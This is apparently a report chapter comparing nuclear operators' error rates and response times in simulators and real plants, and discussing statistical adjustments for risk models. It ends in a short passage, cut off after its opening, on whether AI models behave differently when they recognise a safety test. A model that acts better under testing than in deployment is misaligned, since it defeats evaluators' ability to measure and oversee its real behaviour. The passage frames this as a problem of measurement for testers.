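The most direct way to find the ratio between plant and simulator performance is to measure both for the same kind of event. This ratio reflects every difference between the two settings, including unknown ones, but researchers cannot tell from it which differences are responsible. Plant performance is harder to measure because no researcher is present when, for example, a valve sticks open, and the figures depend on whatever records the crew left.

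Oak Ridge National Laboratory made the largest early attempt to compare simulator and plant performance for the NRC. Bott and Haas proposed a three-stage "calibration" to supply the response times that N660 lacked. Researchers would first collect response times from real events, then work out how simulator times relate to them, and finally use corrected simulator times for rare accidents. The plan assumes that a correction derived from common events also holds for rare ones.

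### Reconstructing real events

Bott and Haas first spent six months checking whether plant records were good enough, with the help of five sites whose managers had volunteered. They searched computerised abstracts of event reports for keywords such as "safety injection", then looked for the full reports on microfiche, which they found 80 to 90% of the time. The reports gave the date and general course of an event but rarely gave the times of the operators' actions, so Bott and Haas had to visit the plants and get these from control-room logs, computer printouts and internal reports.

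Operators usually wrote times in the log only after the event was under control, and often entered a whole task as a single line. The printouts timed the plant's behaviour precisely but seldom recorded what the operators did, so a reader had to infer it. For example, if a relief valve sticks open at a boiling water reactor, the operator must shut the reactor down when the pool that receives the steam reaches 110°F. The operator's response time is the interval between the pool reaching 110°F, shown on the temperature chart, and the reactor shutting down, shown on the alarm printout. The best sources were internal reports by plant engineers who had interviewed the operators, but many events had no such report.

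The sources sometimes conflicted. In one case of a stuck relief valve, the plant's report put the valve's opening at 22:00 and the supervisor's log put it at 22:08. Bott and Haas decided that 22:00 was nearly right and that 22:08 was probably when the operator realised what had happened. The crew took more than eight minutes to respond if the valve opened at 22:00, but may have responded almost at once if it opened at 22:08. When they could not resolve such a conflict, Bott and Haas chose to overestimate the response time.

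They then searched the reports from all American plants for seven kinds of event.

| Event | Reports found | Reports with usable data on operators' actions |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion in the waste-gas system (boiling water) | 16 | 7 |
| Relief valve stuck open (boiling water) | 45 | 8 |
| Loss of AC power (boiling water) | 9 | 0 |
| Safety injection started by mistake (pressurised water) | 49 | 44 |
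| Loss of service water (pressurised water) | 3 | 1 |
| Loss of AC power (pressurised water) | 14 | 2 |
| Steam generator tube leak (pressurised water) | 17 | 1 |

Of the 63 usable events, 44 were mistaken safety injections, in which the emergency pumps start although nothing is wrong. About 40% of the known cases occurred at one plant. Only one usable event was a tube leak. Even with perfect records of all 17 leaks, a crew failure rate of 1% would produce an average of 0.17 failures, so plant records of this kind could never have been used to check a simulator's error rate for that accident.

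Bott and Haas also surveyed operators at the five sites. In the records, the median time to find the cause of a mistaken safety injection and stop it was 1.7 minutes, while the operators' median estimate was 0.3 minutes. The figures for noticing a stuck relief valve and trying to close it were 5.1 and 0.35 minutes. Operators may greatly overestimate their speed, or the records may overstate how long they took. The operators may also have been thinking of a clear-cut fault, like the ones they knew from training.

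### What Oak Ridge compared

Researchers from Memphis State University collected the main set of plant data in 1980 and 1981. A contractor, General Physics, ran the simulator exercises and compared the results with the plant data. Beare and colleagues published the results in 1983 as an "initial simulator to field data calibration".

According to Krois and Haas, the researchers searched plant records for the same types of fault that crews had already faced in the simulator exercises. They had prepared for this by requiring, among other things, that faults chosen for the boiling water reactor exercises happen often enough in plants to leave data. The comparison is therefore weighted towards common faults and provides less evidence about the accidents for which analysts most need a simulator.

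The investigators measured response time for each event. In the simulator, a computer recorded every switch movement, while the plant times came from reconstructions of the events. This measure leaves out everything after the first action, so a crew that pressed the right button quickly and then made several mistakes would count as fast. *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, the programme's final report by Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues, says that the comparison led the investigators to conclude that time alone is an unsatisfactory basis for deciding which tasks to give to operators.

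### Six times faster, or no faster

Experienced operators of boiling water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than crews did in the plant records, and their times varied less. The relatively inexperienced operators in the pressurised water reactor exercises took as long as plant crews typically did, or longer. In a later analysis that used records from the plant the simulator copied, simulator and plant times were closer. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive but "certainly not conclusive".

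Experience is a poor explanation for why the ratio was six in one comparison and about one in the other. Within the boiling water reactor exercises, Beare and colleagues found only a weak correlation between a team's collective experience and its speed, and Krois and Haas report that the effects of experience were inconsistent across the programme. The two comparisons also involved different reactors, faults and plants, which could have contributed to the difference.

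The revised result for pressurised water reactors suggests that some of the apparent simulator effect may instead come from differences between plants, which vary in their alarms, panels and procedures. Krois and Haas mention no similar check on the boiling water reactor result, where a check is more important because the result is so much larger.

Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, separated "step" events, which occur suddenly, from "ramp" events, which develop slowly. In the plants, crews took much longer to respond to ramps than to steps, and their response times varied more. There was no such difference in the simulator, as one would expect if crews there were already watching for problems. Beare and colleagues instead attribute this to the simulator exercises not reproducing the great variety of circumstances in which a real fault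 can arise.

The times were so variable that chance might seem a possible explanation for the ratio of six. Across all events, the 95th percentile of response time averaged five times the median. Response times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal one. For such a distribution, a median estimated from *n* independent events has a 90% margin of error of about

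5^(1/√*n*)

in either direction. With eight events, the median could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.8. With four, the factor is 2.2. Chance is therefore unlikely to produce a ratio of six unless there were very few events, and the more serious worry is a consistent error in the plant times.

### How far the records could mislead

Krois and Haas point out that hand-written logs typically give times to the nearest minute. If a crew responds in 20 seconds and the log rounds the times of both the alarm and the action, the recorded response time will be zero about two times in three and one minute about one time in three. The average is still 20 seconds, so rounding alone does not make crews look slower.

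Rounding response times to whole minutes can distort comparisons of short responses. Bott and Haas estimated typical times for two of their events with the geometric mean, which is zero if any one time is zero. Counting every zero as one minute avoids this problem, but makes a 20-second response look three times as long. An error of up to a minute matters little for a six-minute response. Rounding could therefore account for much of a gap between 10 seconds and one minute, but not for a gap between one minute and six.

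Other weaknesses in the records tend to lengthen the plant times. A crew that deals with a fault in 15 seconds may leave no recorded times, so the events that researchers can reconstruct are probably slower than average. If the Memphis State researchers resolved uncertainties in the same way as Bott and Haas, that would have lengthened the times further. An operator who fills in the log afterwards from memory, however, could err in either direction.

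The true ratio for boiling water reactors was therefore probably smaller than six. However, the plant times for pressurised water reactors came from the same kinds of records and showed no such gap. Poor records alone could explain both results only if they were much worse for one type of reactor than for the other.

In a closer comparison from the same programme, Kozinsky and colleagues turned a real event at a boiling water reactor into a scenario, ran it on that plant's simulator with an experienced crew, and compared the crew's performance with the plant's records. This removes the differences between plants and between faults, but response times vary so much that one event with one crew cannot establish a ratio between simulator and plant performance.

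The researchers wanted the replay mainly to test a computer model that predicts how long operators take to respond. Its predictions for a relief valve failure broadly agreed with plant records. The model drew partly on simulator times, so this agreement is hard to reconcile with simulator times that are six times too short. But the model also used timings from a detailed analysis of the operators' tasks, and Kozinsky and colleagues say it needs more extensive tests.

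### The French comparison

Electricité de France (EDF), the French power company, reached a more favourable conclusion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998) describes how EDF compared real and simulated cases of a mistaken safety injection, the same event that dominated the Oak Ridge search. EDF used automatic recordings and the operators' memories for the real cases, and data sheets from its tests for the simulated ones. Researchers also interviewed the operators soon after each real event about how it had differed from work in the simulator.

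EDF concluded that the simulator accurately shows how long an action takes if the action does not depend on people outside the control room. It also judged that operators' errors are representative, because they control the same process as in the plant. Diagnosis seemed biased, since a simulated fault has no context. EDF also thought that a test cannot show how operators experience an accident.

This comparison offers limited support, because the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency calls the results preliminary and gives no number of events, response times or error counts. "Very similar" could therefore mean within 10% or within a factor of two. The agency gives a reason for the claim about errors but no data. A mistaken safety injection is also easy to reproduce in a simulator, because the procedure sets out the actions in order and the crews followed it scrupulously. At Davis-Besse, by contrast,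 much depended on equipment operators outside the control room, and EDF itself qualifies the claim about times for actions there.

The agency lists 13 differences between simulator tests and real operation. Some are small physical details. Operators at their own plant often mark the gauges to make them easier to read, and they know which ink colour a recorder uses for each measurement. Other differences concern working conditions. Tests normally take place by day, few telephone calls interrupt them, and no extra staff arrive to help.

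Simulators can produce errors that might not happen in a plant, because operators who have come to deal with an accident feel that they ought to do something. In some tests the correct response was to wait 20 minutes until the simulated plant reached the conditions for action. Several operators could not bear the wait, misread an instrument and decided that the conditions had already been met. In a real event they would probably have spent the wait trying to get equipment working again.

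EDF decided that no correction factor was possible because the simulator's effect depends on the event and the measure used, and can go in either direction. French risk assessments for two classes of reactor therefore used the simulator data "as is". But an overestimate for one task does not correct an underestimate for another. Using the data unchanged assumes that performance is the same in the simulator and the plant for every task, and EDF's own finding that the effect varies is evidence against that.

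EDF's researchers also met the operators beforehand to win their confidence and explain the tests, and kept each team for no more than three days to limit the effect of practice. Routine training data, such as those in SACADA and HuREX, are collected without these precautions, so even a firm French result would not necessarily apply to them.

According to Jung and colleagues, the Korean researchers Park, Kim and Jung showed in 2004 that response times in a simulator are directly comparable with those under real stress. Jung and colleagues give this finding in one sentence and don't report the events, the number of crews or the times. They cite it, along with a verdict much like EDF's, to support using simulators as a source of data on human error. But a crew can act at the same speed in a simulator and a plant and still make more mistakes in one of them.

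### Two sets of Korean error counts

Researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute have counted operator errors in both simulators and plants, using nearly the same list of tasks. Jung and colleagues identified 8,584 opportunities for error in 85 recordings of simulator sessions. *Estimating HEPs from the Operational Experience of Domestic Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2016) reports ten errors that operators made while responding to a fault, found in the Korean regulator's investigations of 193 incidents between 2002 and 2013.

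The table gives raw counts because the error probabilities published in these papers are unsuitable for a comparison. Park and colleagues say that theirs are 95th percentiles, meaning the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, and the simulator figures fit the same formula. Such a figure exceeds the observed rate by a larger factor when there are fewer errors. For one error in 1,034 opportunities, the observed rate is 0.10% and the published probability is 0.37%. For 12 errors in 507, the two figures are 2.4% and 3.7%. The observed rates therefore differ by a factor of 24, but the published probabilities differ by a factor of only ten.

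| Task | Simulator, omissions | Simulator, commissions | Plant, omissions | Plant, commissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify an alarm | 0 of 266 | 0 of 266 | 0 of 195 | 0 of 195 |
| Check the state of an indicator | 2 of 1,852 | 0 of 1,852 | 0 of 3,598 | 0 of 3,598 |
| Compare readings | 0 of 367 | 5 of 367 | 0 of 674 | 0 of 674 |
| Judge a trend | 0 of 370 | 6 of 370 | 0 of 316 | 0 of 316 |
| Enter a step in a procedure | 3 of 627 | not counted | 0 of 713 | 0 of 713 |
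| Operate a simple discrete control | 12 of 507 | 0 of 507 | 1 of 1,034 | 2 of 1,034 |
| Control something dynamically | 0 of 125 | 0 of 125 | 0 of 35 | 3 of 35 |

Operators in the simulator failed to use a required discrete control (one with fixed positions, such as open and closed) about 24 times as often as operators in the plants. Plant operators appeared to do worse at dynamic control, which means continuous adjustment, such as regulating the flow of water to a steam generator. They made commission errors in 8.6% of cases, while simulator operators made none.

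If the true rates were equal and the errors independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the first about once in 70,000 comparisons, and one at least as large as the second about once in 100. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, but the two datasets differ in much more than their setting.

The plant data probably omit most errors. HuREX analysts review video of every session, whereas the plant counts come only from incidents serious enough for the regulator to investigate. At the simulator's error rates, plant crews would have made about 22 errors in the tasks in the first five rows of the table, but investigators recorded none. Crews may read instruments somewhat better in the plant, but it is far more likely that misreadings without consequences go unrecorded.

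An omission is also easy to overlook when the operator goes back to the forgotten switch a minute later. If only 4% of such omissions reached the regulator's reports, the true rate in the plants would equal the simulator's 2.4%. Errors in dynamic control are harder to overlook. One of the three such errors followed a turbine trip at the Hanul 4 reactor in October 2003, when the operators failed to control the water supply to the steam generators and caused a significant incident. Differences in reporting could therefore produce both gaps, even if crews performed equally well in the two settings.

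The number of opportunities for error in the plants is also an estimate. *Extracting HEPs from Event Reports of Domestic Nuclear Power Plants* (Park, Kim and Jung, 2016) explains the calculation with an error at the Wolsong 2 reactor, where an operator opened the wrong valve during a weekly test. Crews had carried out the test 335 times without such an error, and each test involves operating 26 simple controls. This gives about 8,700 opportunities and an error rate of 0.012%.

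Analysts can count weekly tests from a calendar, but for a procedure that crews use only after a fault, they have to estimate how often the fault has occurred. The plant's error rate for dynamic control, based on an estimated 35 opportunities, is particularly sensitive to this. If the true number were 105, the rate would fall from 8.6% to 2.9%, and the difference from the simulator could easily be due to chance.

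The method also starts from a reported error and counts how often crews have used the procedure in which it happened. It leaves out procedures that never led to a reported error, which makes the plant rates too high. Unreported errors have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger for a given task.

The two teams may also have classified controls differently. One of the plants' two commission errors with simple discrete controls was setting a wrong amount, but the same paper's list of possible errors includes a wrong amount for rotary controls but not for push buttons. The situations also differed, since 18 of the 85 simulator recordings show serious accidents, such as a steam pipe break followed by a tube rupture.

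Four of the ten plant errors are not in the table because they were actions that no procedure called for. An operator can take such an action at any moment, so the opportunities cannot be counted, and Park and colleagues suggest a rate per hour instead. In the simulator, these actions made up only 11 of 138 errors. The lower share is consistent with crews following procedures more strictly in a simulator, but such actions at a plant are also especially likely to cause an incident and so to appear in a report.

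Park, Kim and Jung (2018), in *Calculating nominal human error probabilities from the operation experience*, extended the plant estimates to 15 types of task, but they used only 13 investigation reports, so each rate still depends on very few errors. In their 2016 paper on event reports, they warned against using simulator data directly because operators often behave differently in real events.

### Whether the simulator ranks tasks correctly

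Simulator error rates that are too low or too high might still rank tasks correctly by difficulty. None of these studies reports a ranking of the same tasks in both simulators and plants, but two of the results are relevant, and neither is encouraging.

In the Oak Ridge data, plant crews responded much more slowly to gradual events than to sudden ones, but simulator crews did not. In the Korean data, error rates in the simulator and the plants rank two types of task in opposite orders. Counting both kinds of error, operators in the simulator made mistakes on 2.4% of simple discrete controls and none of the dynamic tasks, while those in the plants made mistakes on 0.3% of the simple controls and 8.6% of the dynamic tasks. One would expect the plant order, since continuous adjustment is harder than setting a switch, but selective reporting would also produce it.

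Response times would allow a fairer test of ranking. Rounding to the nearest minute seldom changes the order of two events whose median times are several minutes apart, and a tendency to overestimate plant times doesn't change the order if it affects all events equally. With six kinds of event, each timed in both settings, the two rankings would agree completely by chance only once in 720 times. The test would need several well-recorded cases of each event, preferably from the simulator's own plant. In 1985 Oak Ridge was collecting field data for its latest exercises only at the simulator's own plant.

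So far, response time is the only quantity that researchers have deliberately measured in both simulators and plants for matching events. The Korean error counts come from separate projects and cover errors on single steps. None of these comparisons includes a rate for human failure events, which risk models use. They also omit diagnosis, the part of the task that EDF thought the simulator distorts. The Korean simulator recordings contain six wrong diagnoses in 13 opportunities where operators had no explicit written guide, but the published table for the plants has no row for diagnosis.

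## Adjusting simulator rates before they enter a risk model

Comparisons of simulators with plants have not produced a dependable ratio between the two error rates, but a risk model still needs a probability for every crew action. An analyst who suspects that a simulator rate is biased can use it in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption about the ratio *k* = *p*(plant) / *p*(sim).

| What the analyst does | Formula | Hidden assumption |
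|---|---|---|
| Uses the rate unchanged | *p*(plant) = *p*(sim) | *k* is one for every task |
| Multiplies it | *p*(plant) = *k* × *p*(sim) | The analyst knows *k*, and it is the same for every task in the group |
| Widens its uncertainty | *p*(plant) lies between *p*(sim) / *f* and *p*(sim) × *f* | *k* is as likely to be below one as above it, and seldom outside the range from 1/*f* to *f* |
| Updates an earlier estimate with it | *p*(plant) ≈ (α + *wx*) / (α + β + *wn*) | Simulator errors are weaker evidence than plant errors, but do not lean in one direction |
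| Keeps only the ratio between conditions A and B | *p*(plant, A) = *p*(plant, B) × *p*(sim, A) / *p*(sim, B) | *k* is the same in A and B |

In the updating formula, α and β represent the earlier estimate, *x* is the number of errors in *n* simulator attempts, and *w* is the weight, from zero to one, that the analyst gives each attempt.

### Unchanged rates and multipliers

French analysts used EDF's simulator data unchanged, except for accidents during shutdown, for which no suitable tests existed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency describes one reason such tests are difficult. Operators may have to add water to the cooling system while people are working inside the steam generators, and a simulator cannot reproduce that conflict between plant safety and worker safety. For these accidents, the analysts extrapolated from tests at full power and generally made pessimistic assumptions, which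 raise the error rates as a multiplier would, but by an unstated amount.

An explicit multiplier, *k*, is easier to criticise, but calculating it for a task requires a good plant error rate for that task, and an analyst who had that rate would not need the simulator. In practice, *k* comes from a different task or from judgment. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency reports that, for events such as earthquakes, Chung and colleagues (1996) adjusted error probabilities by factors from 1 to 30, depending on how favourable the conditions were.

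Multiplying can also produce impossible results. If half of crews fail in the simulator and *k* is three, the plant's failure rate would be 150%. SPAR-H avoids this when three or more conditions are unfavourable by multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability:

*p*(plant) = *k* × *p*(sim) / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *p*(sim)]

The 50% then becomes 75%. For rare errors, the two formulas give nearly the same result. Multiplying the 1.9% estimate for feed and bleed directly gives 5.7%, and multiplying its odds gives 5.5%.

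A multiplier cannot adjust a simulator rate of zero. Massaiu (2014), in *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, cites simulator studies from the late 1980s in which crews had 1,600 opportunities and made no significant deviations. This shows only that the true rate was below 0.19%, with 95% confidence. An analyst has to choose a figure above zero before multiplying, as HuREX analysts do, and that choice may affect the result more than *k* does.

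### How a bias in time grows

Many human failure events are failures to act in time, so analysts often start from response times instead of error counts. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, timed crews on the simulator of the LaSalle boiling water reactor. They sorted the crews' actions into ten groups and fitted a log-normal curve to the diagnosis times in each group. A risk analyst uses the curve for each group to estimate the chance that a crew will not diagnose the problem in the time available. The method does not adjust the times for differences between the simulator and a real plant.

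With log-normal response times, the chance of exceeding a window *t* is

*P* = 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / σ)

where *m* is the median response time, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms of the times, and Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The table uses σ = 0.98.

| Median response time | Fail to act within ten minutes | Fail to act within an hour |
|---|---|---|
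| 60 seconds | 0.94% | 0.0015% |
| 90 seconds | 2.6% | 0.0084% |
| 390 seconds | 33% | 1.2% |

If crews in the plant take 1.5 times as long as crews in the simulator, the failure probability nearly triples for the ten-minute window and rises almost sixfold for the one-hour window. If they take 6.5 times as long, it rises by a factor of 35 for the ten-minute window and about 800 for the one-hour window. Slowing every crew by a factor of 6.5 moves the median 1.9 standard deviations closer to the limit for both windows. The failure probability rises by a larger factor for the one-hour window because its limit is further out in the tail of the normal curve, where the curve falls more steeply in relative terms.

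These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real action. The value of σ comes from Beare and colleagues' finding that the 95th percentile of response time averaged five times the median, since ln(5)/1.645 is 0.98. The 390 seconds assumes that the sixfold to sevenfold difference for boiling water reactors is accurate, though poor plant records may have exaggerated it. The calculation also assumes that σ is the same in both settings and that the log-normal curve still holds at 60 times the median. Nobody can check the last assumption by experiment, because a rate of 0.0015% means one crew in 68,000.

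The assumption of equal spread is probably wrong as well, because crews' times varied less in those simulator exercises than in the plant records. Correcting only the median would miss the effect of this wider spread. If the plant's median stayed at 60 seconds but σ rose to 1.2, the ten-minute failure probability would be 2.7% and the one-hour probability 0.032%, about 20 times the simulator's figure.

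### What operators say about the difference

The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, a method from the 1980s, also depends on the median. It gives the chance that a crew has not yet responded after a given multiple of its median response time. It has separate curves for skill-based actions (practised until almost automatic), rule-based actions (following a procedure) and knowledge-based actions (working out something new). With the model's usual constants, the chance of no response after three times the median is about 0.03% for skill-based actions, 3% for rule-based actions and 8% for knowledge-based actions.

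Dolby (1990), in *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model*, tested the HCR model with timings from a full-scale nuclear simulator and asked operators how their behaviour in the plant differed. The timings agreed with the model's basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to which of the three types of behaviour the analyst chose, as the percentages above would suggest. Dolby also questioned the model's methods for estimating the median time, particularly when an analyst applies simulator measurements to the plant.

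Asking operators is easy, and they are almost the only people who have worked in both the simulator and the plant. They may be right that they act differently in the two settings but not know by how much. In Bott and Haas's survey, operators' estimates of their response times were far shorter than the times in plant records. Weston and colleagues first planned to group actions by how difficult instructors and operators judged them to be. They dropped the plan because the judgments were inconsistent and had little or no relation to the times crews took. An error of 50% in a median is small by these standards, but it is enough to triple a failure probability in the table above.

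Risk analysts still use methods of this type. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compared the model's successor, HCR/ORE, with the older handbook method for a new risk model of the Gösgen plant in Switzerland. HCR/ORE uses the log-normal formula, so the median has the same influence there.

### Widening the uncertainty

An analyst who does not know *k* can keep the simulator rate as the central estimate and widen the range around it. The usual rules for such ranges come from Swain and Guttmann's handbook, which predates the large simulator databases. In the 1980 draft, published by the NRC, they say they lacked objective data from controlled conditions in either plants or simulators. They relied partly on incident reports, laboratory studies, interviews with plant staff and their own experience with nuclear plants and weapons, and wrote, "we hope that others will verify our speculations". The handbook's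 error rates are therefore not corrected simulator rates, and the draft gives no factor for converting between the two.

Swain and Guttmann give factors for the uncertainty in an estimate. For an estimate below 0.1%, the analyst divides and multiplies by ten to get the lower and upper limits. Between 0.1% and 1%, the factor is three. If operators are following a procedure in unusual circumstances that could trip the reactor, the lower limit is a fifth of the estimate and the upper limit is ten times the estimate. With these last factors, the 1.9% for feed and bleed has a range from 0.4% to 19%. Swain and Guttmann intend the limits as the 5th and 95th percentiles, and they describe the underlying distributions as conjectured.

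To allow for the simulator as well, the analyst has to combine two uncertainties. If chance alone could make the rate wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the simulator by a separate factor of five, the combined factor for log-normal errors is

exp(√(ln²3 + ln²5)) ≈ 7

Widening the range around the simulator rate leaves the central estimate unchanged. An analyst who believes that crews make more errors in the plant than in the simulator should raise the estimate itself.

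An analyst who widens the range of every error rate but treats the ranges as independent will still understate the risk. Risk assessment programs draw each probability at random from its range many times and average the results. But if error rates measured in simulators are too low, they are probably too low for many actions at once. Suppose an accident requires two separate crew failures, and *k* has a median of one and an uncertainty factor of five. Drawing a new *k* for each failure raises the accident's average probability by a factor of 2.6, while using the same *k* for both raises it by a factor of 6.8.

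### Simulator data in a Bayesian update

Bayesian methods start from an earlier estimate, called the prior, and revise it as data arrive. Engineers already use them for pumps and valves. Groth, Smith and colleagues, in *A Bayesian method for using simulator data to enhance human error probabilities*, applied the same calculation to crews. They took their priors from SPAR-H and their data from the American crews who had worked on their own plant's simulator.

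The prior is a beta distribution in which α acts as the number of earlier failures and α + β as the number of earlier attempts. Groth and colleagues set α to 0.5 and chose β so that α / (α + β) equalled SPAR-H's probability. After *x* failures in *n* attempts, α becomes α + *x* and β becomes β + *n* − *x*. They gave every simulator attempt full weight (*w* = 1).

The most informative case was the tube rupture that followed a loss of feedwater. SPAR-H starts from 0.1% and multiplies by ten for barely adequate time, two for high stress, two for moderate complexity and five for poor procedures. The odds formula turns this factor of 200 into a probability of 16.7%, which the prior represents as half a failure in three attempts. One of the four crews failed by the risk model's criterion, and this raises the estimate to 21%. Three failed by the experiment's criterion, which added a 40-minute limit,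 and this raises the estimate to 50%. The definition of failure therefore mattered more than the choice between SPAR-H's figure and the updated one.

For the loss of feedwater itself, the prior was 0.1% and none of the four crews failed, so the estimate hardly changed. Groth and colleagues take this as agreement between SPAR-H and the data, and say that it makes the method more credible. But a prior of 0.1% carries as much weight here as 500 attempts, so even if all four crews had failed, the estimate would have risen only to 0.9%. The result is therefore weak support for the method. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data do little to change a prior of this kind when errors are rare.

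They also say that they expect crews in the same context to respond in the same way in a simulator and in a real event. "Context" here means SPAR-H's eight performance shaping factors, which include time, stress and procedures but not whether the crew expects a fault. The stress ratings describe stress in the simulator. If the same tube rupture would cause extreme stress in the plant, the plant event belongs to a different context, and the four simulator sessions provide no direct evidence about it.

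An analyst who doubts the assumption can set *w* below one, a method statisticians call a power prior. Suppose the prior for a diagnosis is SPAR-H's basic rate of 1%, worth 50 attempts, and the data are the 4 errors in 1,169 opportunities from the feed-and-bleed case. The estimate falls to 0.37% at full weight, and to 0.54% if each simulator attempt counts for only a tenth. If crews really err three times as often in the plant, the true rate is about 1% and both estimates are too low. A low weight slows this bias but doesn't remove it. More sessions would keep lowering the discounted estimate, which would also reach 0.37% with ten times as much data at the same error rate.

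Treating *k* as a second unknown with its own prior is more honest. Simulator sessions then narrow the range for *p*(sim) but provide no information about *k*. An initial uncertainty factor of five for *k* stays at five however many sessions are run, and only plant data can reduce it.

These methods are spreading to larger data sets. Groth, Smith and Moradi (2018) explored a Bayesian approach for the SACADA database in *Exploration of methods for using SACADA data to estimate HEPs*. The NRC has combined simulator data, operating records from nuclear and other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgment for IDHEAS-G, its general method of human reliability analysis. The treatment of *k* matters more when such different sources are combined, because each source has its own *k*.

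### Calibrating one simulator against another

Full-scope simulators and licensed crews are expensive, so Idaho National Laboratory is studying how much researchers can learn from students using a laptop simulator. Its Rancor Microworld simulates a simplified reactor that one person can run. In *A framework to collect human reliability analysis data for nuclear power plants*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) tested 20 nuclear engineering students and 20 professional operators from Korean plants. The students had about three hours of training and the operators had two. Each person then ran three scenarios of normal operations, such as starting up, and three involving faults. The researchers counted errors by the HuREX rules so they could compare the results with HuREX's own data from crews in full-scope simulators.

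The overall error rates look encouragingly similar. Students made 78 errors in 8,307 opportunities (0.94%), operators made 54 in 8,368 (0.65%), and the full-scope crews made 189 in 31,962 (0.59%). The rates for individual tasks differ much more between groups. The table combines omissions and commissions and covers the task types on which all three groups made errors.

| Task | Students, Rancor | Operators, Rancor | Crews, full-scope | Full-scope rate ÷ operators' Rancor rate |
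|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to another procedure | 6 of 132 (4.5%) | 3 of 135 (2.2%) | 1 of 253 (0.4%) | 0.18 |
| Move to another step | 9 of 993 (0.9%) | 15 of 982 (1.5%) | 4 of 71 (5.6%) | 3.7 |
| Operate a simple discrete control | 2 of 1,342 (0.15%) | 2 of 1,323 (0.15%) | 37 of 2,762 (1.3%) | 8.9 |
| Set a continuous control | 23 of 556 (4.1%) | 17 of 565 (3.0%) | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 1.5 |
| Control something dynamically | 22 of 44 (50%) | 15 of 43 (35%) | 29 of 556 (5.2%) | 0.15 |

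On the same simulator, students' error rates were a fair guide to operators' rates, differing by a factor of about two at most. The type of simulator made a much larger difference. Operators on Rancor made far fewer mistakes with simple controls than the full-scope crews did, perhaps because there were fewer controls to confuse or forget. They made far more mistakes in dynamic control, perhaps because they had only just learned the system. These differences happened to balance in the total error rates, 0.65% and 0.59%, so the totals alone would have made the two simulators look interchangeable.

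Idaho plans to measure the gap between students and operators, between Rancor and a more detailed compact simulator, and between that simulator and a full-scope one. Researchers could then convert cheap student data into estimates for professional crews. In *A Framework to Integrate Human Reliability Data Obtained from Different Sources*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2022) propose complexity as a common scale. They score each task on the number of actions, the amount of information, the logic of the steps, the knowledge required and the difficulty of the decisions. In Korean full-scope data, errors become more frequent as this score rises. If the 187 data points from Rancor followed a similar pattern, researchers might be able to use a task's score to convert its error rate.

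Combining data from different full-scope simulators is also difficult. Massaiu, who pooled results from 23 crews and four plants, notes that researchers usually define an error as a departure from a step in one plant's procedure, so the data may become useless when that step changes. The NRC's *A Formalized Approach for the Collection of HRA Data* (2014) recommends measuring how close each crew came to failure, such as the share of the available time it used before starting feed and bleed. This puts plants with different time limits on one scale, but does not remove a bias that all simulators have in common. For example, a crew that uses 20% of the available time in a simulator would use 120% in the plant if it were six times slower there.

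Every stage of Idaho's plan compares one simulator with another, ending with the full-scope simulator. In these comparisons, researchers can choose the fault, give it to both groups, apply the same definition of an error and watch a video of every attempt. They can do none of this for emergencies in a real plant. They can't assign 20 crews to a real tube rupture, and the Korean plant counts probably miss most errors.

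Routine work is an exception because plants start up and shut down regularly, Rancor has scenarios for both, and Carvalho and colleagues have already filmed crews during a startup. If researchers counted errors by the same rules in the simulator and the plant, they could calculate *k* for those tasks. They would then have to assume that *k* also holds in an emergency, when expectation, fear and unfamiliarity probably matter more.

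### Do ratios transfer better than rates?

Analysts sometimes distrust a simulator's absolute error rates but still trust its comparisons. If a misleading gauge makes crews fail five times as often in the simulator, they assume it will have the same effect in the plant and multiply a basic rate from another source by five. A bias that affects both conditions equally cancels out of the ratio. If the biases differ, the ratio is wrong by a factor of *k*(A) / *k*(B), where *k*(A) and *k*(B) are the biases in the two conditions. This error can be larger than the error in either rate.

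This idea can be tested with the Rancor data by treating the full-scope simulator as the plant. Operators on Rancor erred about 230 times as often in dynamic control as with simple discrete controls, while crews in the full-scope simulator erred only 3.9 times as often. Rancor's rate was 8.9 times too low for simple discrete controls and 6.7 times too high for dynamic control, so the ratio was wrong by a factor of 59. Across the five tasks in the table, the typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of 4.5 for the rates and 9.4 for the ten possible ratios between them. Between students and operators on Rancor, whose rates differ little, the typical error is a factor of 1.5 for rates and 1.8 for ratios.

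The ratios came out worse partly by chance, because each one depends on four error counts instead of two, and some of those counts are very small. A laptop also differs from a control room in more ways than a full-scope simulator does. But both comparisons show the opposite of what the claim predicts.

The claim is more plausible for one task under two conditions than for two different tasks, because the two measurements should share more of the same bias. However, response times in the plants differed greatly between gradual and sudden faults, and the Oak Ridge simulator exercises did not reproduce that gap. An analyst who took the ratio of the two response times from the simulator would have used a factor of about one.

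Ratios of failure probabilities can change between the simulator and the plant even when crews are slower in the plant by a constant factor. In the log-normal illustration, where that factor is 6.5, a crew is about 640 times as likely to miss a ten-minute limit as a one-hour limit in the simulator, but 28 times as likely in the plant. The ratio between two median times would be the same in both settings, so it is safer for analysts to take relative times from the simulator and calculate the failure probabilities afterwards.

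## Whether AI models behave differently when they recognise a test

AI companies have much the same problem as nuclear risk analysts. Before releasing a language model, a company wants to know how often it would do something harmful in deployment (use by real people on real tasks). The worst actions are rare, and waiting for them to happen is not an acceptable way to measure their frequency. Testers therefore write fictional situations in which a model could do harm, and count how often it does. A model that recognises the fiction may behave better or worse than it would in deployment, which would make the count a poor prediction.

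### How testers build a situation

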